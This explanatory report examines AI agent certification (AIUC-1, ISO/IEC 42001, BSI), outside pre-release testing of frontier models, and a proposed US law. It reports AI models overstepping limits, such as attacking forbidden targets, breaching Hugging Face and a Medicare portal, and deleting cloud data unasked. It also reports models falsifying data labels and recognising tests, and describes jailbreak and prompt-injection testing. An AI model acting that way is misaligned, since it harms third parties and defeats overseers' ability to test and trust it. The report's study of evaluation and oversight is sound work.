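Replacing the model does not appear to end the certificate. *What is AIUC-1*, a summary by the compliance consultancy CompliancePoint, lists a requirement that vendors test their systems internally before releasing changes that need formal review or approval. Outsiders then test the updated system at the next quarterly test. If the triage agent's supplier replaced the model the day after a test, patients could deal with the new version for almost three months before AIUC tested it. If the supplier updated the model every month, AIUC would test only about one version in three.

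However, AIUC's fixed schedule has the clear advantage that its quarterly tests might catch an update the supplier never mentioned. The FDA's change plans and California's list of changes both depend on a company knowing that something has changed and acting on it.

The AIUC-1 standard changes every quarter. Mindgard reports that the January 2026 revision altered dozens of requirements and added a large group for voice agents. Two vendors can therefore hold AIUC-1 certificates based on different requirements.

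It is less clear what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test. Mindgard wrote in mid-2026 that AIUC had published no repair procedure or grace period, and advised vendors to ask their auditor before signing up. An agent might lose its certificate at once or keep it for weeks while the vendor works on a fix, and a buyer would not know which. A vendor that disputes a result would presumably have to rely on its contract with AIUC. A customer harmed by a certified agent normally has no contract with AIUC and would have to pursue the vendor.

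Older certification schemes are more explicit. DNV is a large certifier of company management systems, and its *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate* requires a formal letter giving the reasons and the evidence. The company normally has 10 working days to respond and appeal against a suspension, and 21 days to appeal against a withdrawal. DNV can also narrow the certificate's scope instead of suspending it, much as California can now restrict Waymo without stopping it.

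DNV and its competitors also answer to national accreditation bodies, which can withdraw their accreditation. Under *Termination or Withdrawal Due to Fraud, Concealment, False Information, or Intentional Violation*, a policy of the US accreditation body ANAB, a dishonest certifier is suspended for at least 30 days before it loses its accreditation, and has 10 business days to submit evidence in its defence. AIUC accredits its own auditors, and no outside body accredits AIUC for this work.

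### One company in four roles

Zeltser, a security executive who has written about such certificates for years, makes the central criticism in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at each of these steps.

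AIUC's help before the test adds to the problem. If AIUC has spent weeks advising the triage agent's maker on its filters, a bad result reflects on AIUC's advice as well as on the product. Some of the companies that shaped the standard also hold certificates under it. UiPath is a "founding technical contributor", and Fieldguide sells software that auditors use to carry out AIUC-1 audits. Practitioners know the most about agents, and standards committees in every industry include many practitioners, but most of those committees don't also issue the certificates.

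Vendors can influence the result. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data it has. The maker of the triage agent could certify a version that suggests a place in the queue and sell a version that reorders the queue. The vendor also picks the auditor, and auditors want repeat business. Zeltser says that auditors who promised "fast and easy" reports have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, the security report AIUC-1 is modeled on.

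Credit rating agencies are the usual cautionary example for private certificates. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings. According to Labenz, an issuer that disliked its rating could threaten to switch agencies. Investors relied on the ratings but neither chose nor paid the agency, and a hospital that relies on a vendor's certificate is in the same position.

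Kvist answers that Moody's had nothing at stake except trust, whereas AIUC loses money if it certifies bad agents. He also points to the UL mark on electrical products, which insurers created because they had data on what was going wrong and an interest in getting the standard right.

AIUC is a managing general agent, a firm that designs and prices policies for insurers. The insurers pay the claims from their own capital, and Mindgard names Beazley as one of them. Dattani told the podcast that AIUC's pay depends on the insurers' profit on the policies, so the company would earn much less or nothing after large losses.

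How much this matters depends on where AIUC's income comes from. In an invented example, 100 vendors each pay $50,000 a year for certification, and 20 of them also buy insurance that earns AIUC $20,000 each in commission. If claims wiped out every commission, AIUC would lose $400,000 and keep $5 million in fees, so the fees would influence it more than the insurance would. If most certified vendors bought large policies, its incentives would be closer to those Kvist describes.

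Many certified agents may never be insured. Dattani expects almost every valuable use of AI to need outside testing, but thinks insurance may be reserved for riskier uses. AIUC would lose no commission if it gave a lax certificate to an uninsured agent. Insured agents can also do harm that the policy does not cover. The first policy, for ElevenLabs, covers financial loss from invented answers and leaked data, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Kvist expects AI insurance to need caps, so other people would bear the largest losses.

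The comparison with UL is weak on an important point, because UL's insurers had claims data. AIUC's own people say on the podcast Security & GRC Decoded that historical loss data no longer works for AI, and AIUC uses its test results in pricing instead. Until enough claims come in, insurers have little evidence for checking whether AIUC's tests predict losses.

However, the insurers could withdraw, and Kvist says AIUC would then go out of business. This deters AIUC from certifying bad agents on a large scale, but it is a weaker deterrent against leniency toward a single large customer. AIUC's central role also prevents the kind of shopping around that Labenz described, because AIUC runs the tests whichever auditor a vendor picks, and nobody else can issue the certificate. That protection will weaken as rival certificates appear.

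LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls it a key design flaw when developers select and pay their certifiers. It addresses proposals for the largest AI developers and would require them to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. LawAI argues that insurers gain from reducing risk because they can then offer cheaper premiums and pay fewer claims. AIUC's founders make a similar case for insurance in Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. But in their own company, the vendor pays the certifier and another party supplies the capital.

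Separating AIUC's roles further would help and would not require giving up the tests. An outside body could accredit AIUC, or a firm that earns nothing from the policy could test the insured agents. AIUC's recent partnership with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, may be a step toward this. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call their joint offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Accountants must be independent of the clients they audit, which addresses the vendor's influence over the auditor but not AIUC's four roles.

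### Certifying the company or testing the agent

Vendors often display a different certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the company's management system for AI. The certifier checks whether the company has policies, assigns responsibilities and manages risks, but does not test how any particular agent behaves.

Suppose the triage agent starts to rank chest pain too low after an update. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check whether the software company has a process for noticing such faults, who is responsible for it, and whether staff followed it. The auditor would not find the fault by questioning the agent, but an AIUC-1 test might reveal it if one of the scenarios involved chest pain. However, a good process for catching faults should still work after the next change of model, when the test result may no longer hold. A buyer therefore has reason to want both certificates. Schellman,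 which audited UiPath for both, also recommends getting both, but it sells both.

ISO/IEC 42001 has the stronger oversight. A separate standard governs the certifiers, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* lists its rules on surveillance, recertification, suspension and withdrawal. Three national bodies have accredited BSI to certify organizations to ISO/IEC 42001.

BSI launched two further schemes in October 2026, alongside its biometric pilot. One, a performance assessment for language models, tests finished applications such as chatbots, document search and summarisers, using the customer's data, instructions and safeguards. Biometric Update reports that the tests can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of toxic language. The customer receives an evaluation of the results that identifies strengths and areas for improvement. The tests measure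 only text, so the assessment could show that the triage agent explains a fever correctly but not that it moves the right patient up the queue.

BSI's risk management assessment covers one product and evaluates how well its maker identifies and controls the risks. It draws on NIST's risk framework for AI and on ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard for AI risk management. Companies that pass receive a certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark to display. The scheme is meant for products that are not legally required to have a third-party assessment.

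| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | One agent's safeguards, and its behaviour under attack | The agent had the required controls and went through AIUC's tests |
| BSI performance assessment | The outputs of one finished application | The application answered this well on these test cases |
| BSI risk management assessment | How the maker handles one product's risks | The maker has identified the product's risks and manages them |
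| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's procedures for AI | The company governs its AI work in an orderly way |

BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. The survey measures demand for certificates, and buyers who trust any certified tool more would also put more trust in one that was wrongly certified.

### Certificates for autonomy

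None of these schemes certifies how far an agent may act without its user. Feng and colleagues proposed "autonomy certificates" for this purpose in 2025. They define five levels by the user's role, which for the triage agent might look like this:

| Level | User's role | The triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The nurse runs the queue and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | The nurse and the agent divide the patients, and she can take over any of them |
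| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the queue and asks for her advice, but she can't edit it directly |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks her only to sign off on serious moves or solve a problem it can't |
| 5 | Observer | The agent runs the queue alone, and she has a log and an emergency off-switch |

The certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, tools and setting. The developer would give a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is like a safety case but argues that the agent acts at that level and no higher. The third party would run private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask the developer to revise the agent or the argument. If the triage agent later gained a tool that edits patient records, the developer would have to submit a new case, because the agent might now need approval in situations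 that nobody had tested. Under AIUC-1, the same change might not be tested until the next quarterly test.

Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation" that determines an agent's level by the least help it needs to pass. The evaluator first runs the agent with no help. If it reaches a set pass mark on every task, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, a person gives approvals, then advice, and then more active help in later rounds, until the agent passes.

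This method may misjudge bad agents. A triage agent that reorders the queue without asking anyone, and often gets it wrong, would fail the first round. If it then passed with a nurse correcting its mistakes, the method could place it at a low level of autonomy, even though it would act at level 5 in the hospital. A safer method would also record what the agent does when nobody offers to help.

The level alone is also a poor guide to harm. Feng and colleagues note that a level 4 agent that needs only one click from a user to do something dangerous is about as risky as a level 5 agent that does it alone. They list approvers who stop reading and click "yes" as an open problem. A hospital that uses a level 4 triage agent on a busy night shift should expect this problem.

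Autonomy certificates are still a proposal. They would be a useful addition to AIUC-1, which covers unauthorised actions but lets the vendor choose the setting in which AIUC tests the agent. Feng and colleagues would let government agencies, nonprofits or companies issue the certificates. If developers paid companies to issue them, the conflicts of interest described above would arise again.

### What a buyer should check

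A buyer should ask for the full report, because the badge doesn't show what the assessor examined. Suppose the hospital is about to buy the triage agent in December 2026, and the salesperson presents an AIUC-1 certificate issued in March. The hospital's staff compare the report with the product on offer:

| Check | In the report | In the product on offer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 2.1, on the supplier's spring model | Version 2.4, on a model released in October | The test results describe a different agent |
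| Tools | Reads patient records | Reads records and reorders the queue | Nobody has tested the riskiest action |
| Data flows | Patient answers stay on the vendor's servers | An outside transcription service also receives them | The privacy review missed one recipient |
| Date | Issued in March, last retest in June | On sale in December | The September retest is missing |

Any one of these would be a reason to ask for new tests before signing. The missing retest is the most serious for the certificate, which should no longer be valid without it. Zeltser warns that a report that describes its scope only as "the agent" usually won't cover what the buyer will use. He also recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He suggests checking how AIUC tested the safety and society areas too, because documents alone can satisfy some requirements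 there.

Fin's guide adds the version of the standard to the list. The hospital could also ask for the results of the first round of tests, before the repairs. A vendor whose agent failed against 25% of attacks in March and 2% in April has fixed a lot, but the first figure reflects how the company builds software without outside checks.

Some buyers can pay, or make the vendor pay, for a closer test. Kvist says AIUC is experimenting with certificates for a single deployment, testing an agent with one customer's policies and users. For the triage agent, that would mean testing in the hospital's record system, with its rule on chest pain and its night staffing. The hospital should also require in the contract that the vendor report within days any failed retest, lapsed certificate or new model, because AIUC-1 does not ensure that the hospital will hear about them.

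## Outside testing of frontier models before release

An AIUC-1 test covers the agent a vendor sells, but the developer of the model inside it decides when that model is ready for release. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and a few laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. No law requires these laboratories to let outsiders test a model before release. The EU's AI Act only recommends it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

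### How a laboratory decides

Leading laboratories publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test for, the thresholds for each, and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process of creating a threat without human involvement.

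Staff test the model against these thresholds. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release. The company then publishes a system card, a report on the tests and safeguards. Outside evaluators can contribute results, but they have no vote. The Frontier Model Forum, the laboratories' industry body, says outside assessments can, "where appropriate", confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and bring in expertise.

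OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much judgement goes into applying a threshold. The company used four biology tests for the High level and compared the scores with those of human experts. On a test of 60 multiple-choice questions, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%. But it had refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct to avoid underestimating a model, which raised the score to 90%. Astra was then above three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High.

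Astra did not cross any of the four thresholds for Critical in biology. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. It based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so a different survey could have produced different thresholds.

In cybersecurity the result was clearer. OpenAI's experts told Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system without giving it any advice, and it built working attacks on both. One such success shows that the ability exists, but a failure shows much less because, as OpenAI accepts, its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do. In tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. A laboratory with only Irregular's result might have given Astra a lower rating.

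OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had released at that level. The rating allowed release but required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient, and the company limited the most sensitive hacking abilities to vetted users.

Outsiders often cannot check such judgements from the published reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several reports with STREAM, a checklist for describing such tests. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met no more than 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met no more than 11 of 23. Two laboratories could also report the same benchmark differently.

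### Who tested Astra

OpenAI's card describes the work of nine outside evaluators. Four are private firms that specialise in jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

| Evaluator | What it tested | Time and access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage in six simulated settings | Three days, two of them with fast access to a near-final version and its written reasoning | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
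| UK AI Security Institute | Conduct in simulated hacking tasks and AI research; readability of its reasoning | Limited time, too short for some planned tests | Attacks on forbidden or unapproved targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge, longer biology tasks, refusals | A pre-release version, a version without biology refusals, and two with safeguards | The highest scores it had seen on two virology tests |
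| Irregular | Hacking | Test environments without public internet access | 86 of 226 challenges solved |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection | A version with safeguards, against 1,810 prepared attacks | 8.5% success within 15 attempts, against 27% for the previous model |
| Four red-teaming firms | Jailbreaks | A test interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |

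The outside testers had better access than a customer would get. SecureBio could measure Astra's knowledge without refusals getting in the way, and the jailbreak firms could see which layer of safeguards had stopped them. But the firms' clean result does not prove there was nothing to find. OpenAI's own automated search, which could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that the company then worked to block.

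Two tests of Astra's tendency to attack off-limits targets gave different results. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking tasks and placed an easier but forbidden target nearby. Astra never attacked the forbidden target, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, did so in 55.4% of cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a simulation in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

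Nobody was harmed, since the targets were simulated. But OpenAI's zero and the institute's 12% describe the same model before the same release, and someone who read only OpenAI's result would have been misled. The second evaluation added the benefit expected from independent tests because the institute wrote its own test instead of repeating OpenAI's. OpenAI published both results and released the model.

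Apollo's figures also need to be read with caution. On the same task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When Apollo's instructions explained the harm that wrong data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, its rate of falsification is below 0.015% with 95% confidence, but only for one task with one set of instructions.

### SecureBio's four days

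NPR reports that OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with Astra. SecureBio disclosed that it received four, spread over six calendar days. It reduced the scope of its assessment. Its disclosure also mentions AEF-1, a standard that states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

SecureBio had a fifth of the time that the standard suggests. It had slightly more time with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, which it could use from 2 to 9 April. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

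Short testing windows probably limit some tests more than others. An evaluator can run a multiple-choice exam in hours, but an agent needs longer to work through a long biology task, and an expert then has to read the output. SecureBio called its GPT-5.5 results on such tasks less conclusive than its exam results.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on Friday 7 August, that it could not rule out the Critical level. An evaluation that began the following Monday and lasted 20 business days would have ended on 4 September, one day after Astra's release. OpenAI could therefore have had a full outside assessment by delaying the release one day, provided that it had a version ready to share in early August.

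The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, wrote AEF-1 as a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. SecureBio, which helped to write it, explains how it applies the standard. In its public reports it discloses:

- which versions of the model and its safeguards it could test, and for how long
- whether that access was too limited for a sound judgement
- who paid, if anyone did, and any other conflict of interest
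- which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, and the results
- whether anything it left out would change the conclusions

The evaluator also has to keep control of its methods, analysis and writing. A developer may read SecureBio's report in advance and point out confidential business information, but it may not remove an unfavourable finding. Under additional rules of its own, SecureBio keeps a set of test questions that it shares with nobody, and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the others. A large gap would suggest that the other questions had leaked. SecureBio also publishes its own reports so that a developer cannot quote its findings out of context.

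AEF-1 is voluntary and places no duty on the developer, so OpenAI did not violate it by giving SecureBio four days. The standard is valuable for the disclosure it provides. OpenAI's card reports SecureBio's scores but not how long SecureBio had, so a reader would not have known from the card alone that SecureBio had cut its work short.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Until such laws exist, an evaluator offered four days can refuse, which leaves the public with no outside test, or accept and let the developer name it in the system card. Accepting and publishing the number of days seems better, but only if buyers read that disclosure as well as the card.

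### When a model recognises a test

Longer tests would not solve the problem of evaluation awareness. Evaluators usually measure it by checking whether the reasoning a model writes before answering shows signs that the model suspects a test.

Apollo found signs of awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. The rate for GPT-5.5 at the very high setting was 27.7%. When OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its own staff, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done.

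Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. The UK institute noted that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the 12% would overstate the danger in real use. The institute was running further experiments to find out whether this was so.

Laboratories and evaluators have three main ways to correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested. They make tests more realistic, set aside the runs in which the model showed suspicion, or give the whole result less weight.

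OpenAI's replayed tasks combine the first two. The company took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from there with simulated tools. To check realism, it showed another model, acting as judge, the original record and Astra's simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

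OpenAI's automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, or 53% fewer for Astra. In tasks where neither model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from Astra recognising the test and behaving better. Even so, about one Astra task in 1,600 drew a serious flag, and OpenAI cautions that its employees' coding work is a poor guide to public use.

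This correction catches only the suspicion that a model writes down, and OpenAI emphasised this limit more strongly when it revised the card on 9 September. The correction also needs enough runs without suspicion, and at Apollo's maximum setting half the runs would have to be discarded. Apollo took the third course. It concluded that, because the model showed so much awareness and the testers had so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

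Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents.

Others think the evidence is still valuable. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they are not doing so for a long-term goal beyond it. Mallen also said it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the specific settings of a test.

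Those two statements are consistent. A claim about one pattern across many models and tests can be well supported even when no single test predicts how a model will behave in a hospital. Comparisons between two models on the same tasks are also fairly reliable, as long as somebody checks both for awareness. Tests are weakest for the purpose a release decision most needs, which is to prove that a model is safe from an absence of bad behaviour. Selsam's warning matters most here, and Astra's rates suggest that the problem is growing.

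### What came to light another way

Some of the most important evidence about frontier models in 2026 came from accidents. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that had not been released, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while working on difficult hacking problems from a benchmark. According to Fortune, OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened. It later deactivated the unreleased model. It also paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its systems.

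The benchmark measured how well a model could hack, but the incident was about whether the model would stay within the test. OpenAI wrote its forbidden-target test afterwards, and that test exposed the tendency in GPT-5.6 Sol more than half the time. Evaluators can easily write a test for a failure that has already happened. The UK institute likewise based its simulation on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects.

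Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four similar accidents, in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. They mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better.

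Outsiders may not learn of such incidents for months. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). A hospital that chose a supplier for its triage agent in July could not have considered the breach.

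Published test results can also change after a release. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A software company that picked Astra for its triage agent on launch day would have relied on the wrong figures for 19 days. On 9 September OpenAI had also added to its explanation of the limits of its alignment tests that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, which buyers needed to know at launch.

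### From one test to continuing access

The Hugging Face incident happened inside a laboratory's own work, so an outside evaluation of a finished model just before release would have come too late to prevent it. Evaluators have therefore begun to examine what laboratories do between releases. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents the companies use internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

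In the autumn, laboratories started to embed outside evaluators for longer periods. In mid-September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators would have access like that of employees. NPR calls it the first embedded evaluation partnership in the field. Anthropic then extended employee-like access to six METR staff (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). OpenAI followed with agreements for Apollo, METR, and two organisations that study the inner workings and behaviour of models, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

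| Arrangement | Access | Rights over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Employee-like, according to NPR | Presumably narrower than METR's, since Anthropic gives its other evaluators more limited rights to publish |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each | The assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

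The right to redact is reasonable because a laboratory has real secrets and some findings could help an attacker, but a company could also call an embarrassing fact confidential. In its report from the spring pilot, METR guards against this by stating that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. This tells readers whether the missing text matters to those conclusions, even though they can't see it.

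Delaying a report could do more damage than redacting it. A critical report published a month after a release is too late for customers who have already built the model into their products. OpenAI can only ask for a delay, but an assessor that hopes to renew its agreement may find it hard to refuse.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fairly describes METR's access, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks a bank examiner's legal authority.

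In September 2026 President Trump unveiled a document signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The document was a sign that the government would not regulate for now. On a narrow reading, a company could keep the second pledge by having its procedures reviewed, without letting an outsider test any particular model. Such a review would resemble an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate more than SecureBio's work on Astra.

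### Conflicts of interest

Conflicts of interest in private certification come mostly from fees, but METR's have other sources. In one report, METR said that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but that access to unreleased models and free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories, and some people involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills it needs against possible bias.

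SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes accepts no money. It discloses which applies and never accepts funding that depends on the results. Accenture has the clearest commercial interest, because another part of the firm works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this.

Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it does not remove the pressure on the person writing it. These evaluators would be difficult to replace. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has promoted legislation for independent verification organisations, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, said that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers.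 Academics and government bodies can help, and the UK institute's finding about Astra is a good argument for using them. The institute does not depend on a laboratory's fees, though it still needed OpenAI to give it access before the release.

### How long a release lasts, and who can undo it

A released model stays available until the company retires it, and the company decides which changes call for new tests. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. For GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the family, OpenAI skipped the tests for the Critical level in biology because Luna had scored below an older model on all the tests for the High level. This is reasonable if the easier tests predict results on the harder ones, but no outsider had to agree that they do.

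In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic switch off Fable 5, its best model at the time, and allowed it back about three weeks later, according to *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter. Tech Jack Solutions' *Five Days, Two Biosecurity Moves* reports that the government relied on biosecurity powers, shut down two models and gave 90 minutes to comply. A hospital whose triage agent ran on Fable 5 would have needed a replacement model, or enough nurses to run the queue by hand, within those 90 minutes.

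Outside evaluators' arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI do not let them block a release or appeal against one, though they can disagree in public. Hospitals and patients have no procedure for contesting a release apart from an ordinary lawsuit.

METR (2026) shows how outside review might work. It reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on the danger of the company's models automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and promised a further review if the final changes materially affected its opinion. Published criticism gives a company a reason to respond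 if it wants to keep its evaluators' good opinion, but a company in a hurry to release can go ahead anyway.

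## The FRONTIER Act: licensed evaluators, emergency orders and appeals

The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925) would require the largest AI developers to hire a government-licensed assessor and would let the government order a dangerous model offline. Laboratories currently let outsiders test their models voluntarily and can ignore the findings. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Congress has not passed it.

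### Whom the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) assigns duties in tiers, based on how much computing power a developer has used and how much money it earns and spends. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
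| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish a risk framework; hire an outsider every year to audit whether the company follows it |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a licence from the Department of Commerce |

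The triage agent's software company trains no frontier model, so it would have no duties. Its supplier might well be in the top tier.

The bill addresses only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A triage agent that ranked 500 patients too low across 200 hospitals would fall outside the definition, even if all of them died.

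Spending is also a rough proxy for danger. A company that trained a dangerous model cheaply could stay out of the top tier. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That limit seems a mistake, because the same amount of computing power tends to produce a more capable model each year.

### A judgement on the framework, not the model

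An IVO would judge whether a developer's whole approach to catastrophic risk is adequate, covering its published framework, governance, monitoring and response to the risks it detects. It would not grant permission to release a model. Nothing in the bill makes a release wait for the IVO's report, so a developer could launch a model before a report is due or even after an unfavorable one.

The IVO's job also differs from the annual auditor's. Suppose a framework includes a test with 60 multiple-choice questions on biology and treats any score below 80% as safe. The auditor would check that the company ran the test and applied the threshold. The IVO would have to decide whether the test is good enough to rely on, which goes further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

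Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, considers this the bill's main strength. The licensed assessors could change their methods as the models change, so Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon go out of date.

Under the standard they would apply, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is looser than it sounds. On a simple reading, a hypothetical model that would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass easily, because its expected loss is $10 billion. The people who would suffer the disaster may not be the ones who benefit, and the best figures on benefits will probably come from the developer.

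### How section 5 would work

The developer picks an IVO from those with a licence. To get a licence, an organisation must give the Under Secretary a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods, how it will prescribe corrections, and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

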